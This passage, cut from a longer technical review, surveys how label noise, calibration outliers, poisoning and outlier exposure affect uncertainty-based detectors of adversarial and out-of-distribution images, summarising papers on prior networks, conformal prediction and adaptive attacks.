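With a common kernel, exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between two inputs, a stray example lowers the variance only nearby. The variance is back to 0.67 at a distance of 1 from the example and 0.98 at a distance of 2. An attacker can therefore benefit only if some permitted change moves the input close to a stray example. The effect reaches much further in the Bayesian linear regression that Arce and colleagues attacked. With a standard prior and unit noise, an input of length 5 in a direction with no training data has an epistemic variance of 25. A single training outlier of length 10 in that direction reduces this to 25/101, or about 0.25, and reduces the variance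 of every other input along that line by the same factor.

A single outlier does less harm in Gaussian process classification than in regression. The formula has the same form, but the matrix in the middle depends on the posterior approximation and can also depend on the labels. With the Laplace approximation and a logistic output, one outlier lowers the variance of the underlying score only from 1 to about 0.81, because a class label carries less information than a measured number.

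Density scores such as Feinman and colleagues' have a similar weakness, but for them the label does matter. If a 3 in the training set has the label "8", it counts towards the density of the 8s. If an attack then makes the network classify a similar 3 as an 8, that image looks less unusual.

These examples show how an outlier could hide an attack, but not how often this happens. Patanè and colleagues cite separate work on making Gaussian processes robust to outliers and labelling errors, while their own guarantees concern changes to the test input. Combining the two would mean bounding how far an attacker can lower the variance when some training inputs are wrong.

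### What wrong labels teach a classifier

Wrong labels affect a classifier's probabilities in two nearly opposite ways. In one, the classifier learns how often the labels are wrong and becomes less confident about everything. Suppose that 9% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other classes. The best prediction for a perfectly clear photograph then gives the correct class a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The entropy of this prediction is 0.50 nats, whereas it would be zero if all the labels were correct. With 40% of the labels wrong, it is 1.55 nats, against a maximum of 2.30. Clean images therefore have entropies closer to the high values that a detector looks for.

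A large network can instead memorise the wrong labels, especially late in training. It then predicts the wrong class with high confidence near each mislabelled example. An ensemble may not reveal the error, because its members learn from the same labels and may all memorise it.

The two main tests of label noise measure the detection of out-of-distribution inputs, not adversarial ones. In the larger test, *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) applied 20 detectors to each of 396 image classifiers. The researchers trained the classifiers on clean labels, labels with real human errors, or labels with artificial errors at the same rates. The out-of-distribution images included house numbers, textures, food and satellite pictures.

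The median AUROC fell by more than 5% when 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. The table shows how four of the detectors performed with real labelling errors. The highest class probability is the simplest measure of uncertainty. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors measure distance in the network's features, and GRAM compares the correlations between features at several layers with those in the training data.

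| Detector | Clean labels | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.825 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.961 | 0.879 | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.863 |
| GRAM | 0.945 | 0.895 | 0.888 | 0.886 |

Each figure comes from whichever network, starting point and stopping time worked best for that detector and set of labels, so typical results are worse. This selection may also explain why the Mahalanobis detector appears to improve between 9% and 17%.

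Much of the decline occurs because a classifier trained on wrong labels makes more mistakes on ordinary images, and most detectors can't tell these images from unfamiliar ones. If a is the classifier's accuracy, the overall AUROC is exactly

a × AUROC for correctly classified images + (1 − a) × AUROC for misclassified images

Suppose a detector's AUROC is 0.95 on correctly classified images and 0.50 on misclassified ones. The overall AUROC is 0.93 if the classifier's accuracy is 95%, but 0.82 if it is 70%, even though the detector performs the same on each group. When the highest class probability was used as the detection score, the median AUROC on misclassified images was about 0.5. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of 0.6 or more on these images, and all four used the network's internal features.

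Random labelling errors spread evenly across images usually harmed detection more than real human errors at the same rate, even though classification accuracy was similar. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that human errors cluster in certain classes and ambiguous images, so the classifier can learn where to be uncertain, whereas random errors lower its confidence everywhere. Stopping training early helped almost every detector, as one would expect if memorisation is part of the problem.

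Detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance need a mean for each class and a covariance matrix. Estimating these from a large training set with wrong labels worked better than using a small validation set with correct labels, even when more than 30% of the training labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10, the training set had 50,000 images and the validation set had 1,000. Removing outliers may therefore make detection worse overall if it means discarding too many examples.

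Some of these findings should also apply to adversarial inputs. If wrong labels make a classifier uncertain about more clean images, those images will cause false alarms whatever kind of input the detector is meant to catch. But nobody has measured how wrong labels change the scores of attacked images. Images attacked with PGD often have lower entropy than clean ones. If label noise raised the entropy of clean images but not of attacked ones, an entropy detector would rank clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones even more often.

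### "Uncertainty collapse"

Training methods designed to cope with wrong labels, for example by finding and relabelling suspicious examples, can restore most of the lost accuracy. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether they also restore the detection of out-of-distribution inputs. Here are the results for six of their seven methods on CIFAR-100 with random label errors at a rate of 50%. The "similar" out-of-distribution images come from CIFAR-10, and the "dissimilar" ones from five other collections, such as house numbers and textures.

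| Training method | Accuracy | AUROC, similar images | AUROC, dissimilar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 79.3% | 0.761 | 0.639 |
| UNICON | 77.6% | 0.757 | 0.761 |
| PSSCL | 77.0% | 0.774 | 0.732 |
| DivideMix | 75.6% | 0.768 | 0.604 |
| LongReMix | 75.5% | 0.762 | 0.725 |
| RRL | 74.6% | 0.478 | 0.566 |

The most accurate method ranked only fourth at detecting dissimilar images. On similar images, five of the methods were nearly equal and RRL was worse than guessing. On CIFAR-10 with the same error rate, RRL was 93.9% accurate but again detected poorly, with AUROCs of 0.483 and 0.511.

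Mao and colleagues trace the failures to ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong with low confidence. They call it "uncertainty collapse" when a detector can no longer distinguish these images from unfamiliar ones. For one CIFAR-10 classifier trained with 50% label noise, such images made up 5.7% of the test set. The AUROC for separating them from unfamiliar images was 0.5, compared with 0.9 for images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence.

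To test whether these images were simply hard to classify, Mao and colleagues compared networks trained with clean and noisy labels. For DivideMix, the AUROC for separating misclassified images from unfamiliar ones fell from about 0.71 with clean labels to about 0.50 with noisy ones, even though the network trained on noisy labels made fewer mistakes. This suggests that wrong labels change how a detector scores mistakes as well as how many mistakes the network makes. Mao and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training with artificial auxiliary outliers.

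The figures need independent confirmation. Most come from a single training run. In the results for human labelling errors, five of six methods have exactly the same AUROC on two different sets of labels, which looks like a copying error. The breakdown by confidence for CIFAR-100 with 50% noise comes from a classifier with only 32% accuracy, far below any in the main comparison. It is clearer that methods with similar accuracy can differ greatly in detection, so good accuracy after noisy training doesn't show that the uncertainty estimates have recovered.

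### A threshold set too high

Outliers can disable a detector even if the classifier is perfect and the uncertainty score ranks inputs well. A defender usually sets the threshold on a separate calibration set that is supposed to be clean. If 3% of that set are outliers that score above every clean input, a threshold at the 95th percentile still flags 5% of the set. Only 2 of those 5 percentage points come from clean inputs, which make up 97% of the set, so the detector flags 2/97, or 2.1%, of clean inputs instead of the intended 5%.

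The detector raises fewer false alarms but also misses more attacks. If clean scores follow a bell curve and adversarial inputs score two standard deviations higher on average, the shifted threshold catches 48% of attacks, compared with 64% for the intended one. The AUROC on a clean test set doesn't change, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Outliers with unusually low scores do little harm. If 3% of the calibration scores lie below all the clean ones, the detector flags 5.2% of clean inputs instead of the intended 5%.

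Outliers do the most harm when the defender allows few false alarms. If the limit is 1%, outliers that make up 1% of the calibration set push the threshold up to the highest clean score. Small calibration sets are also risky because a few outliers can have the same effect. Yao and colleagues used 100 articles, so five very unusual ones would have accounted for all the false alarms allowed under a 5% limit.

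### Outliers planted by an attacker

An attacker who can tamper with the training or calibration data can choose the outliers that do the most harm. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, study this for conformal prediction, which expresses uncertainty as a set of classes instead of a single score. A set with several classes indicates more doubt than a set with one. The method scores each class and includes those that reach a threshold τ. It chooses τ from the scores of the correct classes in a calibration set, so that the prediction set for a new input contains the correct class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Poisoned data can make the sets far too large, or empty.

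Their defence limits the influence of any single calibration example. It splits the calibration data into parts, computes a separate threshold and prediction set for each part, and includes a class in the final set only if enough of the separate sets contain it. A planted example can affect only one part, however extreme it is. With 22 parts and a target of 90%, a class has to appear in at least 18 of the 22 sets. An attacker therefore needs to control at least five calibration examples to exclude a class that would otherwise appear in all 22.

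On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 calibration images, more than 93% of the final sets were guaranteed to keep all their classes if an attacker inserted, deleted or relabelled up to four calibration examples. The guarantee against added classes is stronger, because a class that appears in only two of the 22 sets would need to appear in 16 more to enter the final set. With 15 poisoned examples, over 87% of the final sets were still guaranteed not to gain a class. On clean data, the final sets contained the correct class 90.2% of the time.

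Poisoned training data are much harder to withstand. Scholten and Günnemann split the training set into 100 parts, trained a classifier on each, and based the scores on the classifiers' votes. If an attacker poisoned four training examples, they could guarantee that just over 34% of the prediction sets would keep all their classes. The protection also made the predictions less informative, as the average prediction set contained 3.2 of the ten classes, compared with 0.94 when they protected only the calibration step. When an attacker could poison three training and three calibration examples, the guarantee covered just over 31% of the prediction sets.

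These guarantees assume that the attacker doesn't change the test input, so they don't show whether a prediction set would reveal an adversarial input. They also depend on the number of bad examples rather than their share. If 3% of the 1,000 calibration images had ordinary labelling errors, those 30 errors would be enough to affect all 22 parts.

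## Does training on a separate set of natural outliers improve detection?

Training on a separate set of natural outliers makes a classifier much better at recognising other unfamiliar inputs. Few researchers have tested whether it also makes adversarial inputs easier to detect, and their results are mostly discouraging.

### How outlier exposure works

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, take a trained classifier f and continue its training with the objective of minimising

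E_in[−log f_y(x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σ log f_c(x′)]

The first term is the usual loss on a training example x with correct class y. The second term applies to the outliers x′ and sums over all K classes. It is smallest when every class gets the same probability. With three classes, a prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) on an outlier gives a loss of 3.08, while an even prediction gives the minimum of 1.10. The constant λ was 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and these values left the classifier's accuracy almost unchanged.

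For the small-image classifiers, the training outliers came from a huge collection of web pictures, excluding any that also appear in the CIFAR sets. Hendrycks and colleagues then tested each classifier on outliers from other collections, flagging an input if its highest class probability was low. The false-alarm columns give the share of ordinary images flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers.

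| Training data | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 1.000 | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The test outliers didn't have to resemble the auxiliary ones. A house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs became better at recognising emojis, for example.

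The choice of auxiliary data still matters. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. The variety of outliers helped more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier exposed to ten classes from CIFAR-100 had an average area under the precision–recall curve of 78.5%. Thirty classes raised this to 85.1%, but fifty only to 85.3%. With the web pictures, 50,000 outliers worked almost as well as the full collection.

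Training on outliers that are too easy to recognise also does little to improve detection. In the text experiments, detection was much better when the researchers first made the outliers look more like the training text. Without this change, the network could satisfy the objective by learning superficial cues, such as differences in formatting.

### Why the gain need not extend to attacks

The objective determines the best prediction wherever there are training examples or outliers to learn from. If p_in(x) and p_out(x) are the densities of the two sets at an input x, and p(c | x) is the true probability of class c there, the loss is smallest at

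f_c(x) = [p_in(x) p(c | x) + λ p_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)]

This is a weighted average of the true class probabilities and an even spread. With ten classes, λ = 0.5 and an image that is unmistakably a cat, the best probability for "cat" is 0.70 if outliers are as common as training images near that image, and above 0.99 if they are a hundred times rarer. The outliers therefore lower confidence only where they are reasonably common relative to the training data.

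An adversarial image of a cat differs from a real cat image by only a few intensity levels per pixel, and an outlier set of lorries, textures and landscapes contains nothing that close to a real cat image. Training on those outliers teaches the network to be uncertain about different content, but the attack keeps the content and adds a faint pattern that the network treats as evidence for "dog". Nothing in the training objective requires the network to be uncertain when that pattern is present.

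One can object that the training objective also shapes predictions between the training examples. If a network has learnt where to be confident and where not to be, an attacker has fewer inputs that escape detection. Prior networks are based on this reasoning, and their training objective specifies more precisely what the network should output for an outlier.

### A flat target for outliers

A prior network is a Dirichlet network with one target distribution for training data and another for outliers. Malinin and Gales introduced the idea in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018). For a three-class problem, the target for a training image of the first class might be a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (100, 1, 1). This is a sharp distribution, with nearly all its probability on predictions that strongly favour the first class. The target for an outlier is (1, 1,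 1), the flat distribution, which treats every possible set of class probabilities as equally likely. The entropy split for these two targets is

(100, 1, 1): 0.11 = 0.10 + 0.01

(1, 1, 1): 1.10 = 0.83 + 0.27

so both predictive entropy and mutual information are much higher for the outlier.

Outlier exposure trains a network only to give equal average probabilities to the classes. A Dirichlet distribution with parameters (50, 50, 50) meets this target, although its mutual information is close to zero. A prior network has to learn the flat Dirichlet distribution specifically.

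Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the network's output, averaged over both kinds of data:

E_in KL(target(x) ‖ output(x)) + E_out KL(flat ‖ output(x′))

One of the two possible mistakes produces a much larger divergence than the other. If the network outputs (100, 1, 1) for an outlier, the divergence is about 140, because the flat target gives substantial probability to predictions that have almost none under the output. If it outputs (1, 1, 1) for a training image whose target is (100, 1, 1), the divergence is only about 6.6. A later version of prior networks reverses the order of the two distributions in the divergence.

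### Prior networks under attack

In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) trained prior networks on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the outliers. They also trained a second version that added FGSM images generated during training. The baselines were an ordinary network, with entropy as the detection score, and the same network with Monte Carlo dropout, with mutual information as the score. The prior networks also used mutual information. They tested five networks of each type against FGSM, BIM and BIM with momentum.

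They measured how often an attack both changed the prediction and escaped the detector, and called this the joint success rate. They set the detection threshold so that this rate equalled the share of clean images that the detector flagged. A joint success rate of 80% means the detector also flags 80% of clean images. The table compares the highest joint success rates for fixed attacks with the networks' detection scores, out of 100, for three kinds of unfamiliar images.

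| Network | House numbers | LSUN scenes | Tiny ImageNet | Highest joint success, both BIM attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8 | 91.4 | 88.7 | over 90% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.7 | 89.3 | 86.9 | over 90% |
| Prior network, natural outliers | 98.5 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 80% |
| Prior network, natural outliers and FGSM | 98.5 | 95.1 | 94.9 | 15% |

Training on natural outliers made the prior network much better than the baselines at recognising unfamiliar images, but it remained nearly as easy to attack. Its worst result came at a budget of 30 on the 0–255 pixel scale, whereas the baselines failed at small budgets. It withstood FGSM attacks, but even the baselines could detect those. Adding FGSM images to the training data barely changed the scores for unfamiliar images but cut the highest joint success rate from 80% to 15%. The paper's favourable conclusions therefore depend heavily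 on the version trained on attacks.

Even the modest improvement from over 90% to 80% may not come from training on outliers. The prior network also had a different output and training objective, and it was not compared with a version trained without outliers.

Malinin and Gales explain the weakness using the off-manifold hypothesis. CIFAR-100 photographs are natural images, so they lie on the same manifold as the training data. A network can learn from them where the training data's part of the manifold ends, but a perturbation that pushes an image off the manifold moves it to a region that neither dataset covers.

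In another experiment, they tested attacks made against one network on others of the same type trained from different starting points. All four types detected most of these attacks, but the prior network trained only on natural outliers did worse than the other three, including the ordinary network. This is further reason to doubt that its uncertainty had become more reliable near the training data.

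Malinin and Gales also tried an adaptive attack that keeps the shape of the output but swaps the top two classes. If a prior network outputs (100, 3, 1), the attacker aims for (3, 100, 1). Entropy and mutual information don't depend on the order of the classes, so a detector that uses them couldn't distinguish the two outputs. With a budget of 40, the attack reached its target in almost every case on the ordinary network, but in only 45% of cases on the prior network trained with natural outliers and 40% on the one also trained with FGSM images. The AUROC of the prior networks fell by about 10 percentage points, and only after many steps.

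They take this as evidence that prior networks are hard to evade, but their own earlier results contradict that for the version trained with natural outliers. BIM had a joint success rate of up to 80% without any knowledge of the detector, and an attacker who knows about the detector can still use BIM. The adaptive attack's low success therefore more likely reflects a poor objective, which requires the network to produce one particular distribution when the attacker needs only a wrong class and low uncertainty. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on dropout failed for a similar reason. Kopetzki and colleagues' later attacks targeted the uncertainty directly and succeeded against a prior network.

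### The same detectors with and without exposure

A cleaner test of a detector is to retrain the underlying classifier with outlier exposure and repeat the same attacks. *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports this test for five classifiers and five fixed attacks, 25 cases in all. One classifier recognised MNIST digits, two recognised CIFAR-10 photographs and two recognised house numbers. The outliers were 50,000 handwritten letters for the MNIST classifier and 50,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures for the others.

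Only one of the five detectors uses uncertainty. It is Feinman and colleagues' combination of dropout variance and feature density. The other four look at where an image lies among the network's internal features:

- The detector that Zhao and colleagues propose draws a tight sphere around the training images of each class, at an early layer and again near the output, and flags images that fall outside.
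- The early-layer detector draws a single sphere around all the classes.
- The Mahalanobis detector measures distance from the class means.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how fast the number of neighbouring examples grows with distance.

Comparing their results with and without exposure gives these changes in AUROC:

| Detector | Better | Equal | Worse | Average change | Largest fall |
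|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' own | 13 | 2 | 10 | +0.008 | 0.07 |
| Dropout variance and density | 6 | 1 | 18 | −0.033 | 0.21 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 15 | 0 | 10 | −0.007 | 0.15 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5 | 2 | 18 | −0.030 | 0.22 |
| Early-layer sphere | 5 | 1 | 19 | −0.008 | 0.06 |

Zhao and colleagues correctly report that their own detector did equally well or better in 15 of the 25 cases, and they call the value of exposure for their method inconclusive. They understate the changes for the other four detectors by describing them as generally insignificant. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on one house-number classifier, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector fell from 0.985 to 0.763. The detector that uses uncertainty got worse against this attack on all five classifiers, by 0.115 on average. However, many of the smaller changes could be due to chance,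 since the paper gives only one figure for each case and doesn't show how much it varies between training runs.

All 13 gains for Zhao and colleagues' own detector came against three attacks that tend to stop soon after the label changes: the version of BIM that stops at the decision boundary, the saliency-map attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Exposure never helped against FGSM or the version of BIM that continues past the boundary, and it lowered the score by up to 0.07 against that version of BIM. Perhaps exposure leaves a wider gap between the classes, so that an image just across the boundary looks more unusual, while an image pushed well into the wrong class still looks normal. The detector based on dropout and density doesn't show this pattern, so the explanation can't be general.

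These results don't show how exposure affects uncertainty estimates alone. The dropout detector also includes a density score, and Zhao and colleagues trained its final weights on FGSM, so either could have caused the decline. On out-of-distribution images, exposure improved a detector based only on the highest class probability in 17 of 18 cases. They didn't test that detector on adversarial inputs, which would have answered the question most directly.

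They also tested it on "fooling images", which are meaningless patterns evolved until a network assigns them to a class with at least 99.9% confidence. These images are made to deceive a network, but they look nothing like the training data. Exposure raised the AUROC for all five classifiers, in one case from 0.166 to 0.639. One would expect this if training on natural outliers makes a network less confident about unfamiliar content, whether or not that content was made to deceive it. But the improvement was of limited practical use, because at a 5% false-alarm rate the detector caught at most 31% of the fooling images.

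### The costs of exposure

Training a network to be uncertain about a large, varied set of pictures may also make it uncertain about images it should classify confidently. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure. They compared the two under covariate shift, which changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, as blur or a different camera would. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on the shifted images by more than 10%, and also lowered it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen the weight λ to preserve accuracy on ordinary images, but such a weight may not preserve accuracy on shifted ones.

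A blurred photo of a cat and an adversarial one both still show a cat, but the detector should accept the blurred one if the classifier gets it right. If training on outliers makes the classifier uncertain about blurred images, the detector raises more false alarms. The defender then has to raise the threshold to reduce them, and misses more attacks.

Li and colleagues found that exposure improved the detection of most kinds of unfamiliar images, but not of handwritten digits, which probably differ too much from the photographs used as outliers. Detection also depended on similarity to the training outliers when they gave a classifier an extra "outlier" class. They trained it to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. An attacker who makes a cat look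 like a dog to the network is likewise producing an input that resembles a known class more than any outlier.

A second possible drawback is that the classifier's uncertainty becomes a worse guide to its own mistakes. The formula for the best prediction under exposure shows how this can happen. Suppose one photograph clearly shows a cat, but similar animals are as common among the outliers as cats like it are in the training data. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the best prediction gives "cat" a confidence of only 0.70, even though that answer is always right. Another photograph is blurry, and only 80% of photographs like it show a cat, but no outliers resemble it, so its confidence stays at 0.80. A system that rejects the less confident prediction would reject the clear photograph and keep the blurry one, which is more likely to be wrong. Without exposure, the clear photograph would have a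 confidence near 1, and the system would reject the blurry one instead.

*OpenMix* (2023) cites several earlier papers that found that no existing method was good at detecting both out-of-distribution and misclassified inputs. It proposes a different way of training with outliers, aimed at misclassified inputs, and reports that the resulting network can detect both. If that holds up, the difficulty of detecting both comes from how outlier exposure uses the outliers rather than from the outliers themselves.

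A successful attack makes the network misclassify an image, so detecting it requires uncertainty that is high when the network is wrong. Outlier exposure instead trains the network to be uncertain about images whose subjects fall outside its classes. An adversarial image near a decision boundary looks much like an ordinary borderline mistake, so a method that is poor at giving ordinary mistakes higher uncertainty than correct predictions will probably do poorly on such an image too. Performance on ordinary mistakes is a weaker guide for attacks like PGD, which cause mistakes with much higher confidence than most natural images do.

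### Generated outliers

A hand-picked set of outliers will always miss some kinds, and most of the outliers in it lie far from the training data. A generative model can produce unlimited outliers closer to the training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models* (2020), Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues built such a generator for the evidential networks they had introduced two years earlier.

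Their system creates outliers by adding random noise to an autoencoder's code for each training image and decoding the result. A small network, the generator, learns how much noise to add, guided by two other networks called discriminators. One discriminator learns to distinguish the altered codes from real ones, and the other learns to distinguish the decoded images from real ones. The generator learns to make the codes hard to distinguish, which keeps the outliers similar to the training data, while making the images easy to distinguish.

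The classifier then learns to separate each class from the generated outliers. Its output for class k estimates a ratio of densities, which serves as the evidence:

e_k ≈ p(x | class k) / p(x | outliers)

An image that is 40 times as likely among dogs as among the outliers provides 40 units of evidence for "dog". An image that is much more likely among the outliers than in any class provides almost none, so its Dirichlet distribution is nearly flat. An extra penalty discourages evidence for the wrong classes on training images, which addresses the network's own mistakes as well as foreign content.

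Sensoy and colleagues trained the network on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested whether its entropy could identify images from the other five. The AUROC was 0.775, the highest among the anomaly detectors they compared. On MNIST, with the digits split the same way, it was 0.965. They also attacked the network with FGSM and found that its entropy rose towards the maximum as its accuracy fell. This pattern was clearer than in ordinary, Bayesian or earlier evidential networks.

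A detectable attack should raise entropy, as this one did, but FGSM often does so even in ordinary networks. The paper didn't test a multi-step or adaptive attack, and it plots average entropy instead of reporting detection rates. The new network also differs from the earlier evidential one in both its loss and its outliers, so it's unclear how much the generated images contributed.

Real outliers have improved detection more than generated ones in at least one comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues used a 2018 method that trains a classifier alongside a generative adversarial network (GAN). On CIFAR-10, the GAN's images raised the AUROC for out-of-distribution inputs from 0.881 to 0.896, and fine-tuning the same network on real outliers raised it to 0.972. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 0.672, 0.693 and 0.779.

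The generator's objective also determines which weaknesses the outliers can expose. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a GAN to produce images that look like the training data but belong to none of its classes. The GAN's objective rewards visual similarity to the training images and high mutual information in an already trained ensemble. They designed the images to be a harder test for detectors. Leading methods, including deep ensembles, did consistently worse on them than on the standard benchmarks.

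Such images could also serve as auxiliary outliers, but they would tend not to resemble the attacks that evade an uncertainty detector. Those attacks make the ensemble's members agree on the wrong class, whereas the generator's objective favors images on which the members disagree.

*RODEO* (2025) trains an outlier detector on generated images adapted to each dataset and tests it under a strong attack, 1,000 steps of PGD. The choice of generator made a large difference. With adversarial training, the detection score on clean CIFAR-10 data was 87.4 out of 100, compared with 58.2 when the outliers came from an alternative technique. Under attack, the 87.4 fell to 70.2. Without adversarial training, the clean score was higher, at 93.1, but the attack reduced it to 0.0. The score on handwritten digits, also without adversarial training, fell from 98.4 to 0.0.

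## Does training on adversarially perturbed outliers improve detection?

A detector trained on natural outliers can still fail in two ways. An attacker can alter an image from a known class, such as a dog, so that the classifier labels it a cat and the detector accepts it. An attacker can also alter an image from an unknown class, such as a chimpanzee, until the system accepts it as a member of a known class. So far, this report has used "adversarial input" to mean only the first kind.

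Training on perturbed images has helped to detect both adversarial attacks and unfamiliar images, at least when the attacks resemble those used in training. But the two tasks need nearly opposite training signals. An attack detector should flag a perturbed image of a dog, whereas a detector of unfamiliar images should accept it because it still shows a dog. Success at one task is therefore little evidence of success at the other.

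### An extra class for altered inputs

The most direct approach is to give the classifier one more output and train it to put every adversarial input there. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) called this output the outlier class in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They argued that adversarial inputs must follow a different distribution from the training data, since a good classifier would otherwise classify them correctly. A statistical test could confirm the difference from about 50 inputs but couldn't identify which ones an attacker had altered, so they added the outlier class to judge inputs one at a time.

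A classifier with an outlier class was tested on handwritten digits, Android apps and medical data. On two of the three datasets, it put more than 80% of adversarial inputs in the outlier class. On the third, it seldom detected them, but the attacker needed perturbations 150% larger. The classifier also correctly classified many of the undetected inputs that had small perturbations.

Stronger attacks defeat this defence. Adding an outlier class to a classifier with K classes makes a classifier with K + 1 classes, so an attack that can target any class can target a wrong one among the original K. Carlini and Wagner did this on MNIST with changes only about 10% larger than they needed without the detector. Grosse and colleagues concede in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks get past their method, though these attacks need more computation.

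The outlier class also requires the classifier to switch from "dog" to "outlier" when each pixel changes by only a few intensity levels. Harmless noise of a similar size might then cause the same switch. Standard adversarial training avoids this by keeping the label "dog", but it does not train the network to flag altered pictures.

### A target that is uncertain but correct

A prior network can in principle classify an adversarial input correctly and still flag it as uncertain, because it outputs a class prediction and a separate measure of how much evidence supports it. In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), Malinin and Gales trained a network to do this after fixing a problem with the training objective.

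The original objective, which minimises KL(target ‖ output), works poorly on ambiguous images. Each training image has a single label, and the target depends on that label. Suppose there are three classes, and images of a certain kind have the first label half the time and the second label the other half. With the paper's settings, the targets are Dirichlet distributions with parameters (101, 1, 1) and (1, 101, 1). Over many such images, the objective fits one Dirichlet distribution to an equal mixture of these two targets, and the mixture has a sharp peak at each of two corners of the simplex.

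This divergence heavily penalises an output that gives little probability to a region where the target has a lot. The output must therefore cover both peaks, and a single Dirichlet distribution can do that only by spreading out. The best fit has concentration parameters of about (0.28, 0.28, 0.17), which give the third class an average probability of 0.23 although none of the labels were for that class. The mutual information of this fit is about 0.62 nats, more than twice the 0.27 of the flat distribution used as the target for outliers, so a familiar but ambiguous image would look more unusual than a real outlier.

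Malinin and Gales reverse the divergence and minimise KL(output ‖ target). The average is now over the logarithms of the targets. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of a Dirichlet density is linear in its parameters, so averaging the logarithms averages the parameters:

½ KL(output ‖ Dir(101, 1, 1)) + ½ KL(output ‖ Dir(1, 101, 1)) = KL(output ‖ Dir(51, 51, 1)) + constant

The new target has a single peak midway between the two classes. Its mutual information is only 0.009, and almost all of its uncertainty is aleatoric, as it should be for an ambiguous image. On CIFAR-10, reversing the divergence cut the prior network's error rate from 14.7% to 7.5%, slightly below an ordinary network's 8.0%.

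For detecting attacks, Malinin and Gales put adversarial inputs in the place of natural outliers. They generated these with FGSM during training and gave them a wide target that still favours the correct class. With ten classes, the two targets are:

| Input | Parameter, correct class | Parameter, each other class | Average probability of correct class | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
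| Clean | 101 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.343 |

A network that met both targets would still classify the altered picture of a dog as a dog, because every other class would have a probability of only 0.09. But the mutual information would be ten times higher than for a clean picture.

### What the adaptive attacks achieved

Malinin and Gales again used an attack that swaps the two most likely classes and so leaves the entropy unchanged. The attack ran for up to 1,000 steps and could change each pixel by up to 30 levels out of 255, almost four times the usual limit of 8.

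They again used the joint success rate, the share of attacks that change the prediction and escape the detector when the detector flags an equal share of clean images. On CIFAR-10, the rate reached 0.5 for an ordinary network and for one with standard adversarial training, and the detectors for both networks did no better than chance. Monte Carlo dropout was only slightly harder to defeat. For the prior network, the rate was 0.25 after 1,000 steps. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was smaller. Attacks made against one prior network failed completely against others trained from different starting weights.

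The figure of 0.25 probably understates what an attacker could do. The attack controlled only the class probabilities, which determine the entropy but not the mutual information. The detector for the ordinary networks used entropy, which the attack preserved, while the detector for the prior network used mutual information. Malinin and Gales also tried to match the whole Dirichlet distribution, but this was harder to optimise and produced weaker attacks, so they left it out of the main comparison.

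They also describe 0.5 as the maximum joint success rate. That holds for an attack that at best matches the uncertainty of clean images, but an attack that pushes uncertainty below the clean level can exceed 0.5. In their 2018 experiments, BIM had exceeded 0.9 on ordinary networks without any knowledge of the detector.

Even if the rate of 0.25 is accurate, the system must flag a quarter of all clean images to limit the attack's success rate to a quarter. The extra computation an attack needs is also only a modest obstacle, as it was for attacks on sampling methods. Malinin and Gales claim only that successful attacks require more computation, and they note that they tested only maximum-norm attacks.

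### Perturbing the auxiliary outliers

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives an example with a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure. The classifier correctly has low confidence on a picture of a chimpanzee, but after a change of at most 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, it is highly confident that the picture shows one of its ten classes. Outlier exposure had made the network uncertain on the outliers themselves but not on images very close to them.

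The natural remedy is to combine outlier exposure with adversarial training. A method called ALOE minimises

E_in[max L(f(x + η), y)] + λ E_out[max L(f(x′ + η′), uniform)]

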